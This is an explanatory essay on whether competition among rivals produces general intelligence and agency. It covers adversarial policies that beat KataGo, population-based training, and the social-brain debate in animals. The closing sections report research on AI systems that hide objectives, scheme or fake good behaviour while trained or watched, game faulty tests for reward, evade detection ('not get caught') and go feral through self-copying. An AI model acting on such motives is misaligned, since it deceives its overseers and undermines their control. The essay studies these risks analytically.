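Go provided a more striking exception. KataGo, a program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The opponent's strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

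The attacking program loses even to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges whether certain ring-shaped groups of stones are in danger of capture. Such groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo had little opportunity to learn about them. This creates a cycle that includes a superhuman player, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was to start some of KataGo's practice games from positions like those in the attack. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But a new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games by again exploiting ring-shaped groups, even when KataGo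 searched about a thousand times as much as it needs for superhuman play.

The second defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, the researchers alternately trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker and trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final defender usually beat all nine attackers it had trained against. Yet a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender used a moderate amount of search. The defence did partly work, since this attacker won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. The last attacker in the series, however, won 42% of games even when the defender searched very deeply.

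To human players, the successful attacks were only slightly different and about equally easy to stop. The defender had learned to stop particular versions of the attack without learning the general principle.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program still lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent that is equally strong and plays the same way gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions. They didn't test this explanation directly.

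Go programs still seem to have this weakness. In a livestream reported by 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, the programs are stronger. When South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

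### Training against many rivals at once

The usual remedy for cycling is to make each new candidate face other opponents as well as the latest champion. Colonel Blotto, a game that Balduzzi and colleagues used in their experiments, shows why this helps. Each player divides 10 coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The division (6, 2, 2) beats (5, 5, 0), which beats (2, 4, 4), but (2, 4, 4) beats (6, 2, 2). A learner that trains only against the latest winner can cycle through these three divisions forever. A learner that must do well against an equal mixture of all three might find (3, 5, 2), which beats (2, 4, 4) and draws with the other two.

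Past champions are one source of such mixtures. In *Digital Red Queen*, facing more past champions reduced cycling. Another method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a population of strategies and calculates an equilibrium mixture of them. It then trains a new strategy against that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested a variant that trains each useful strategy only against those it already beats or draws with. Training rock to beat paper would turn it into scissors, so the variant develops each strategy's existing strengths instead, which keeps the population diverse.

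With the same amount of training, this variant did best in both Blotto and a second, similar game. Self-play did worst when the researchers evaluated only its final agent. When they included every agent it had produced, self-play slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO in Blotto but still came last in the other game. Some of the benefit of population methods may therefore come simply from keeping old strategies.

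Czarnecki and colleagues studied how large a population must be to avoid cycling through the same strategies. In their simulations, each new strategy had to beat the existing population on average, and then replaced the population's oldest member. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best strategy in almost all the real games. In some artificial games, no population was large enough to prevent cycling. They also proved that if a population contains every strategy in one of the cyclic groups, anything that beats the whole population must belong to a better group. But nobody can know how large the groups are without analysing the entire game.

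More recent results also suggest that diverse opponents help but do not remove every weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player task in which agents trained with PSRO, or in a league of varied opponents, were generally harder to exploit than an agent that trained alone, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of them more than half the time. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent that learned simplified poker by training against a league of its own best versions. It learned to exploit weak opponents while remaining competitive against equilibrium strategies.

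Self-play can produce a strong agent without a population. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that trained this way, then held first place on the public two-player ladder during a two-month trial. But KataGo was also superhuman against ordinary opponents. A high ranking shows that an agent beats the people and programs who happen to play it, but the agent may still have a weakness that a specially trained opponent could find.

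### Which rivals make an agent general?

Competition can help evolution find good solutions but also make them less general. In an experiment by Pagie and Mitchell, evolution produced high-quality strategies in 86 of 100 runs when the training cases evolved too, compared with 2 of 100 when they didn't. The evolving cases helped by exploiting the flaws of poor strategies. But this also led strategies to adapt to the cases that were common at the time, and Pagie and Mitchell found evidence that this could make even high-quality strategies less general.

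This weakens the boldest part of Harris's conjecture, that close enough competition eventually produces general reasoning. Competition selects for beating the rivals present. An agent becomes more general only if those rivals are so varied that no narrow set of responses can beat them all. The number of rivals is a poor measure of this variety. For example, KataGo played millions of games against opponents almost identical to itself, and nine rounds of attackers added mostly variations on one idea.

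Go also shows how far superhuman performance can be from general reasoning. An amateur who hears a short explanation of the ring attack can defend against versions of it they have never seen. KataGo still lost to new versions after training on many examples of the attack, even though it can examine thousands of positions before each move.

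## Did competition with others drive the evolution of animal intelligence?

Evolution is the only selection process known to have produced general reasoners without copying existing ones, and it is part of the reason the amateur can defend against the ring attack after one explanation. Language models can also work on unfamiliar problems, but they learned from text that people wrote. If rivals drove the evolution of animal intelligence, this would be strong evidence for Harris's conjecture. Biologists have argued about whether they did for fifty years, and much of the evidence points to food rather than rivals as the cause.

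### Intelligence for dealing with others

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primates need their intelligence mainly for living with one another, because finding food seemed too easy to require it. In a group, an animal's best move depends on how the others will respond, as in chess. This became known as the social intelligence hypothesis.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's book *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988) emphasised manipulation. A young baboon that sees an adult dig up a root might scream as though the adult had attacked it. If its mother chases the adult away, the young baboon can eat the root. Adults that see through the trick keep their food, so selection favours subtler tricks. This is the kind of interactive competition Harris had in mind.

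Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist, made the idea testable. In 1992 Dunbar compared primates by their neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex (a brain region associated with learning and memory) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. The ratio was higher in species that live in larger groups, but it did not correlate with the share of fruit in their diet. One reason to expect a link with group size is that the number of relationships grows faster than the group. A group of five contains ten pairs of animals, and a group of 50 contains 1,225. Each animal in the larger group has 49 relationships of its own, and the other animals have 1,176 among themselves.

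According to *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness*, different versions of the hypothesis emphasise manipulation, social learning or cooperation. Only the emphasis on manipulation clearly supports Harris. A group contains allies and teachers as well as rivals, so even a firm link between group size and intelligence wouldn't show that competition was responsible.

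In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that competition in particular might favour intelligence, because other animals hide and distort the cues an animal relies on. If owls find mice by the rustle of leaves, selection favours quieter mice, so the owls' use of the cue makes it less reliable. An owl that combines several cues is harder to fool. The argument applies to predators and prey as much as to members of a group, but selection might produce sharper hearing rather than better reasoning.

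### Fruit or company?

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) tested the social explanation on more than 140 primate species. Most earlier studies had used fewer than 50, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Food for thought recipe for bigger brains*. After allowing for body size and how closely species are related, the researchers found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Neither group size nor mating system explained the differences in brain size.

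DeCasien's own account, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, describes how the project began with two conflicting results. One earlier study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another in species where both sexes have several mates. Both teams took their result as support for the social brain hypothesis, which suggests that the hypothesis is too vague about what counts as a complex social life.

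Eating fruit might favour intelligence because fruit ripens at particular times and places and often has a protective skin. But fruit also provides more energy than leaves, so a fruit-eater may be able to sustain a larger brain whether or not finding fruit requires one.

Later studies have partly revived the social explanation. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found that both factors played a role. *Why big brains?* also links brain size to both in primates, but only to ecology in carnivores. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that the answer depends on the measure of brain size. Sociality is associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet is associated with brain size relative to the body.

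This matters because nobody knows which measure best reflects intelligence. In one comparison of mammals and birds, performance on tests of self-control was linked to absolute brain size, only weakly to relative brain size, and not to group size. Results can also differ between parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* used population density as a rough measure of social challenge and the distance an animal travels each day as a measure of foraging challenge. Density mattered about as much as distance for the size of one region at the front of the brain, but had no clear effect on the size of another.

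The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that brains may have grown for some other reason and then made larger groups possible. In Shultz and Dunbar's own causal analysis, the neocortex predicts group size.

The effects of diet and group living are also hard to separate. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, links larger brains to living in large groups as a defence against predators, but argues that brains could grow much only in species that switched to eating more fruit. Foraging may itself involve competition, because a monkey looking for ripe figs has to reach them before other monkeys do.

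A few studies measure rivalry more directly. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 104 primate species that found larger brains in those where the ranges of neighbouring groups overlapped more. Overlap is a plausible sign of conflict between groups, but it has the same problems of causal direction and measurement as group size.

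The pattern is even less consistent outside primates. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, review results that include the following:

| Animals | Where researchers found larger brains |
|---|---|
| Birds | Species in groups of about 5 to 30, rather than solitary species or large flocks |
| Whales and dolphins | Species in medium-sized groups |
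| Bats | Species with monogamous females |
| African mole-rats | Solitary species |
| Reptiles other than birds | Solitary species |
| Carnivores | No general link with sociality, except in the dog family |

The hypothesis can still hold as a general tendency despite these exceptions. *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) combined 584 results from 103 studies and found overall support for it, whether the studies measured brains or behaviour. But most of the studies were of primates, other mammals and birds, and the tendency links intelligence to sociality in general rather than to competition.

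### What magpies learn from one another

Researchers can test the behaviour of animals within one species instead of relying on brain size. Ashton, Ridley, Edwards and Thornton gave four tests with food rewards to 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of three to 12 birds. The birds had to reach around a barrier, learn which colour of lid covered the food, relearn this when the colours switched, and remember where food was hidden. Birds from larger groups did better overall, and *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* reports that food intake, body size and fear of new objects did not explain the difference.

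Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, points out that this result is about development. It suggests that growing up or living in a large group trains a magpie, not that large groups select for cleverer magpies. Smulders also asks whether the factor common to all four tests is intelligence or just motivation. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, a later study, supports the idea of training. It found that group size predicted young magpies' test scores 300 days after they left the nest, but not at 100 or 200 days.

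Rivalry itself has had mixed effects on learning. *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* reports that birds that were often the target of aggression did better on a learning test, while birds that had aggressive encounters with many different group members did worse.

Blackburn and colleagues then studied contests between groups of magpies. They watched 89 adults for about 428 hours in total and gave the birds four tests of memory, learning and judging quantities. Birds that took part in more contests did no better on these tests. But when the researchers played 17 birds the songs of either one or three strangers, the birds with more experience of contests distinguished more sharply between one stranger and three. Like the agents that trained on hide-and-seek, these birds seem to have got better at the contest without getting better at unrelated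 tasks. The sample is small, however, and contests early in life might have a broader effect.

### A brain that has to earn its energy

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to go beyond correlations by modelling the energy a brain uses and the energy it helps obtain. Each female in the model divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, which she uses to obtain more energy.

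In the model, a female faces four types of challenge: foraging alone, foraging with a partner, competing against another individual, and competing with a partner against another pair. The researchers put measured energy costs for human tissue into the model and searched for the mix of challenges that would make human-sized brains and bodies evolve.

The best match was 60% foraging alone, 30% foraging with a partner, 10% competition between pairs and almost no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, close to the observed average of about 1.3 kg for women. These percentages describe how often individuals faced each challenge, not how much each challenge contributed to the size of the human brain. In the best match, competition between pairs and cooperation both make the brain smaller. Cooperation does so because an individual can rely on a partner's skill instead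 of growing a larger brain.

In the model, competition sometimes produces an arms race in brain size. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains why this doesn't lead to human brains. When one individual becomes more skilled, competitors can become more skilled too, whereas foraging doesn't get harder in response.

Suppose the chance of success is a person's skill divided by the sum of their skill and the difficulty of the challenge. If skill and difficulty both start at 1, the chance is 50%. Doubling the person's skill raises it to 67%, and it stays there if the challenge comes from nature. If the challenge is a rival who also doubles their skill, the chance falls back to 50%, and both people now have a larger brain to feed. In the model, frequent competition led either to brains that were too large on bodies that were too small, or to a collapse in which individuals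 stopped investing in growth and reproduced early.

This is evidence against a simple arms race, but the model tests only part of Harris's idea. It treats skill as a single quantity, so rivals can become stronger but can't invent a new trick that calls for a different response. Such tricks are how rivals were supposed to make the world more complex.

In the model, human-sized brains also evolved only if young individuals kept gaining a lot from each additional skill. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might have made this possible, because there is more to learn when others have already accumulated knowledge. The model doesn't include culture, so this is speculation. If it is right, learning from other people mattered more to the evolution of the human brain than competing with them.

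*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended the model to follow evolution step by step, and reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species of humans and their extinct relatives. In this version, selection acts directly only on fertility, which depends on the number of mature egg follicles. Genes for a larger brain spread because females with these genes also tend to have more follicles later in life. González-Forero concludes that the large human brain could be a by-product of selection for fertility.

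That conclusion depends partly on how the model defines success. The model gives everyone of a given age the same chance of survival and makes fertility proportional to follicles, so selection acts directly only on follicles. The brain is still useful in the model, since skill provides the energy for everything else. González-Forero also accepts that the model shows a possible reason human brain size evolved, without establishing that it was the actual reason.

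### Large brains in solitary animals

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish (cephalopods) offer a separate test because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. They have some of the largest brains for their size among invertebrates. They can navigate and solve problems, and some use tools or play. But most live alone, die soon after breeding and give their young little or no care, so they have few chances to learn from one another.

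Basava and colleagues collected data on 79 species from nearly 4,000 papers. They found that species living on or near the seafloor had larger brains, relative to body size, than those living in open water. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.08 and 1.07. Species in shallower water also tended to have larger brains. Sociable species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, by 0.26 standard deviations, but the range for this estimate included zero. The result was similar when the researchers left out octopuses, the most solitary group.

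Eleven species that merely tolerate company may have somewhat larger brains, but they are too few and too varied to support a firm conclusion. The habitat result is ambiguous in the same way as the fruit result. Shallow seafloors have more varied life than the open ocean, so living there may demand more intelligence, but they also provide more food to support a large brain.

Cephalopods are a strong counterexample to the claim that large brains require life in a complex society, but a weaker one to Harris, because a solitary animal can still have rivals. Fish hunt cephalopods and compete with them for food, and many cephalopods escape by camouflage or mimicry. Researchers have recorded cannibalism in at least 21 of the 79 species, so an octopus that meets another octopus may have good reason to predict what it will do. Sterelny's argument about hidden and distorted cues applies well to such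 an animal, even if it never joins a group.

### Would danger be enough?

Richens and colleagues suggest that their account could "explain away" theories that attribute intelligence to social complexity or uncertain food supplies. Their theorem involves no other agents. They argue that the risk of death could be enough to make an animal need a world model, which could then support other abilities, including reasoning about uncertainty and other minds.

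But the theorem can't replace the social and ecological hypotheses, because it assumes broad competence, and they are meant to explain why the benefits of such competence outweighed its drawbacks.

Danger alone doesn't explain why animals evolved intelligence. As McElreath notes, most organisms thrive without a brain, and they too die if they fail at essential tasks. An animal can inherit a fear of snakes, so a risk of death favours planning only if the dangers are too varied for inherited responses to handle.

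Selection also depends on how well an animal does relative to other animals, whereas the theorem compares an agent with the best possible policy. If every animal in a population handles unfamiliar situations badly, a variant that handles them slightly better will spread, even if it still fails too often for the theorem to imply that it has an accurate model.

Foraging, predators and companions could all have made some animals' problems so varied, and comparisons between species can't fully separate their effects. These comparisons can show that some animals evolved large brains without living in groups, but not that any did so without rivals. All animals feed on other organisms or their remains and share their food supply with competitors that are also evolving, so biologists have no animals that evolved without interactive competition to compare with the rest.

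## What do these results imply for the emergence of agency in AI?

Every animal has rivals, but developers often train AI systems without any, by scoring a network only on its own output. If agency depended on rivalry, these systems would be unlikely to become agents. But people use "agency" for several different things, and a system can have some of them without the others. A robot that delivers post illustrates four:

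| Part of agency | In the post robot | What selection theorems establish |
|---|---|---|
| World model | It has information about which corridors connect | Low regret on varied goals with several steps requires this information |
| Run-time planning | It compares routes before setting off | Not required, since a large enough table of answers would do |
| Stable goals | It tries to deliver the post every day, in any building | Only that some inconsistent preferences lose money, under disputed assumptions |
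| Pursuing goals outside training | It keeps trying when nobody is scoring it, and may resist anyone who tries to stop it | Nothing |

In the world-model theorems of Nayebi and of Richens and colleagues, a researcher gives the agent each goal, so neither result concerns what the agent would do without an assigned goal. A world model is also neutral between goals, just as a floor plan is equally useful to a robot that delivers letters and one that steals them.

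A chess program has the first three parts but not the last. It models the game, plans its moves and always tries to win, but it never tries to stop anyone from switching off the computer, because its model contains only the board.

### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. If it did, a researcher could infer from a robot's deliveries alone that something inside it was planning. An enormous lookup table seems to be a counterexample, because it can behave like a planner without containing any plans.

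Garrabrant replies that something has to fill in the table, and perhaps only an agent could find the right entries. The conjecture then becomes that there must be an agent-like architecture in the system itself, in its history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. For example, the *Sphex* wasp responds to the same stimulus with the same routine every time, but evolution found that routine through a kind of search. This version is easier to defend but less useful for understanding AI. Every trained network has a search process in its history, so the conjecture could be true even if no network ever planned anything.

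Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, looks for the structure in the system itself. Altair's working definition of an agent has three components: a world model, a planning module that uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that picks the best result. The proposal is to run every possible policy in a wide range of environments and keep the set

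{ π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }.

These are the policies π that score at least *r* after *t* steps and have a description no longer than *n*. The limit on length is there to exclude lookup tables, which need a row for every possible series of observations. The environments must also vary enough that no simple trick works in all of them. If they were all mazes without loops, for example, following the left-hand wall would always succeed.

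Altair hopes to prove that the policies left in the set must have at least a certain degree of agent structure, on a scale where a lookup table might score 0 and an ideal agent 1. This isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined the scale. A proof would apply to a real AI system only if its training penalised long descriptions, which gradient descent doesn't do directly.

Winter Cross proves a modest result of this kind in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*. Cross treats a policy as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads the goal and the history so far, and the state it ends in determines the next action. A lookup table here is a finite list of responses plus one default action for everything else.

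Suppose a robot works in a series of buildings. Each route in the first building has one fork, each route in the second has two, and so on, so the *N*th building has 2^N destinations. A sign at each fork points to the robot's destination. The first 20 buildings have about 2.1 million destinations in total. A robot that always turns left reaches 20 of them. A robot that stores 1,000 routes and otherwise turns left reaches at most 1,020. A robot that follows the signs reaches them all.

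Cross proves that as the environment grows, a table's performance can't grow faster than that of its default action. A policy whose performance grows faster than that of every default action therefore can't be a table, and its machine must contain at least two loops that lead to different actions. The robot that follows signs has one loop for "the last sign pointed left" and another for "the last sign pointed right". The robot meets the theorem's conditions without a world model or a plan, and Cross accepts that this structure is "a long way" from agency.

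Nayebi's results on structure also do not establish all three of Altair's components, because they constrain what information an agent holds but not whether it has a planner or values. If an agent's tasks divide into separate blocks, low regret favours a matching division in the information it holds. Under an assumption that rules out superfluous memory, any two agents whose regret approaches zero must also distinguish the same situations when they make decisions.

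The lookup-table objection has also come up for language models. Readers of *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, replied that a model passes much more from one step to the next than the single word it has just written. Later steps can also use the results of earlier internal calculations, which allows longer reasoning than a table of short computations would.

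### Objectives that training doesn't check

Some trained networks do plan, as the Sokoban experiments found, so the lack of a theorem doesn't make learned optimisers unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues worried that such a system's objective might differ from the one its developers scored it on. Training rewards what a system does, and different objectives can lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose that in every training building, the person waiting for the post sits in the brightest room. A robot that plans routes to that person and a robot that plans routes to the brightest room get the same score, so training doesn't favor either. In a building where the person sits in a dark room, the second robot will use its ability to plan to carry the post efficiently to the wrong room. A robot with only stored routes would more likely get lost.

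The more serious possibility is that a system has an objective about what happens after training and can work out that it is being trained. It might then perform well only because doing so keeps its objective intact and gets it deployed. It would score as high as a system with the intended objective.

### Predicting motives from what training rewards

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to predict which objectives training will favour. Their unit of selection is a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. One could measure a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the probabilities of different actions change. They judge how strongly training favours a pattern by how much the actions it produces cause it to keep its influence once the AI is in use.

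Suppose developers train a coding agent and reward it for each test its program passes. One of ten tests contains a mistake, so a correct program passes nine. A program written to satisfy the faulty test as well passes all ten. An agent that only wants to do what the developers intended will score nine, and training will push it towards other motives. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds that would score ten:

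| Motive | Why it passes the faulty test | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | It wants reward, or continued influence, for its own sake | Probably keep doing whatever training would reward |
| Scheming | It wants something later, such as long-term power, and must be selected to get it | Seek power when an opportunity arises |
| A "kludge" of narrower drives | It wants tests to pass, among other things | Depends on the particular drives |

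Whether training produces narrow drives or more general motives depends partly on how varied it is. Narrow drives fail in situations they don't fit, so variety favours more general motives, just as it favoured general procedures over stored answers. But developers might use only a few kinds of reward, and then one narrow drive for each would be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied at Anthropic that exploited flaws in its rewards when coding but behaved well in conversation.

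Other influences may outweigh reward. Current models often finish training without exploiting a flaw because they never tried to, and much of their behaviour still comes from imitating human text. Mallen and Shlegeris also consider a counting argument, that scheming is more likely because so many long-term goals would lead to it. One reader objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn.

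Developers also test models before release, and they might credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward will accept and reveal its motive. A schemer, or a fitness-seeker that wants continued influence rather than reward, has reason to refuse because being caught could prevent its deployment. Testing can therefore remove reward-seekers but leave competent schemers and influence-seekers, although a schemer that can't tell a test from a real opportunity may also get caught.

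The behavioral selection model is a framework for reasoning, not an experimental result. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that an AI's own reflection, which the original model leaves out, may be the main influence on its motives. It also notes that culture strongly shapes human motives, and predicts the same for AI systems once they can communicate and remember over long periods.

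The answer depends on how developers calculate the reward and when they test, so the model has to include these details. This fits a doubt that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised in the comments on Wentworth's original post. Shah thought selection theorems might give a better picture of agency, but did not expect one to show, from the assumption of intelligence alone, that an AI would cause a catastrophe. Shah was more interested in studying particular ways of developing advanced AI. A later reviewer of the post liked the programme but had seen little research on it since.

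Wentworth replied that theorems could help researchers find learned optimisers inside networks, since they don't yet know what kind of structure to look for. The results of Altair and Cross suggest that this won't be possible soon.

### Competition between AI systems in use

Selection continues after training, as companies copy and modify successful AI systems and drop others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this could become natural selection, which needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how successfully variants spread. Hendrycks also argues that evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the conditions that make animals cooperate are unlikely to make AI systems cooperate with people.

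For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. If the two agents start out equally common and this advantage lets the second spread 5% faster in each generation of AI systems, it will be about 11 times as common as the first after 50 generations. A human generation takes decades, but an AI system could be copied and altered in minutes. Competition would also push companies to give their agents more freedom and check them less, so careful developers could lose to careless ones.

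*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. An AI that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable systems counts as selfish, even if it has no goals. Selection for such traits therefore wouldn't show that AI systems had become agents, although it could still reduce people's control.

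### Breeding dogs and losing track of cats

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks's three conditions also hold for dog breeding, which has produced many obedient and gentle animals because breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing. Evolution favours selfishness when nobody directs it, but developers decide which AI systems to copy and can select for whatever traits they prefer. Boudry and Friederich call such systems "domesticated", but a domesticated system can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, as people have bred fighting dogs.

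By this standard, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power, they would "go feral". Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous, but they suggest that even then, intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. People could lose control of the systems in either case.

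Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition needn't make a technology less safe. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. They accept that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and is harder to understand, but they point out that breeders also managed without understanding genes. This comparison has limits, since in their own example breeders unexpectedly produced some poisonous varieties of potato.

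The comparison with breeding is weakest where developers can't see what they are selecting. Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and an AI system's objective is not a visible trait. Customers may not notice that an AI agent behaves well only because someone is watching, since this is less obvious than a plane crash.

Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would need to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so the argument from deception may be circular. They add that natural selection would have to build up the trait over many generations without developers noticing. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't answer Mallen and Shlegeris, whose schemers could arise during the training of a single system. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they don't involve natural selection. They also set aside the argument that almost any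 goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, however it acquired the goal.

### What does selection among AI agents favour?

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compare training by gradient descent to the development of one organism, and later selection by developers, customers and regulators to evolution. They also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, since agents can compete even when none of them can adapt.

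These results suggest that training agents on their performance relative to others could favour spite and deception. Suppose an action lowers an agent's score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. Taking it reduces the agent's reward by 1 if the reward is its own score, but increases it by 2 if the reward is its lead over the rival. Learning from human text could also produce similar tendencies without any such contest. For example, people often assume that one side's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss, and a model could pick up this mistake from what they write.

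An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Hammond and colleagues describe, shows that the outcome of selection can depend heavily on the model the agents are based on. Populations of language-model agents played a repeated game in which they could cooperate, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Among agents based on Claude, cooperation stayed at about 80% to 90%. Among those based on GPT-4, it started at about 70% and declined, and among those based on Gemini, it was often below 60%. All three faced the same game and the same kind of selection, so competition alone didn't determine how the agents behaved. The experiment used only five runs for each model and the models are now old, so its ranking of companies' models means little today.

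### Does training without rivals make strategic agents less likely?

An agent is strategic if it chooses its actions partly based on how it expects others to respond. Harris's exemption for neural networks seems partly justified here, because a network that learns Sokoban with a fixed scoring rule has nobody to predict. It may plan very well without any information about other minds. Training with rivals, however, directly rewards predicting, blocking or misleading them. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

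This is a weaker reason for confidence about language models. They learn from text by people who bargained with and deceived one another, so they can acquire strategic skills before any competition. Their later training can also reward predicting the people or programs that grade them, even if the grader isn't a rival. In the coding example, the agent gains a point by working out that a test is wrong and giving the answer the test accepts anyway. If developers then change their tests in response to what they find, a system with the goal of being deployed faces something like an adaptive opponent, even if it never meets another AI.

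Training an AI without rivals therefore removes one reason for it to become strategic, but other reasons remain, and nobody has measured how much difference this makes. Hammond and colleagues say it is largely unknown whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether any such difference survives further training or carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Researchers could test this by training copies of one language model with each kind of reward, on the same tasks and against the same opponents, and then comparing how the copies treat people and other agents when their behavior doesn't affect their score.
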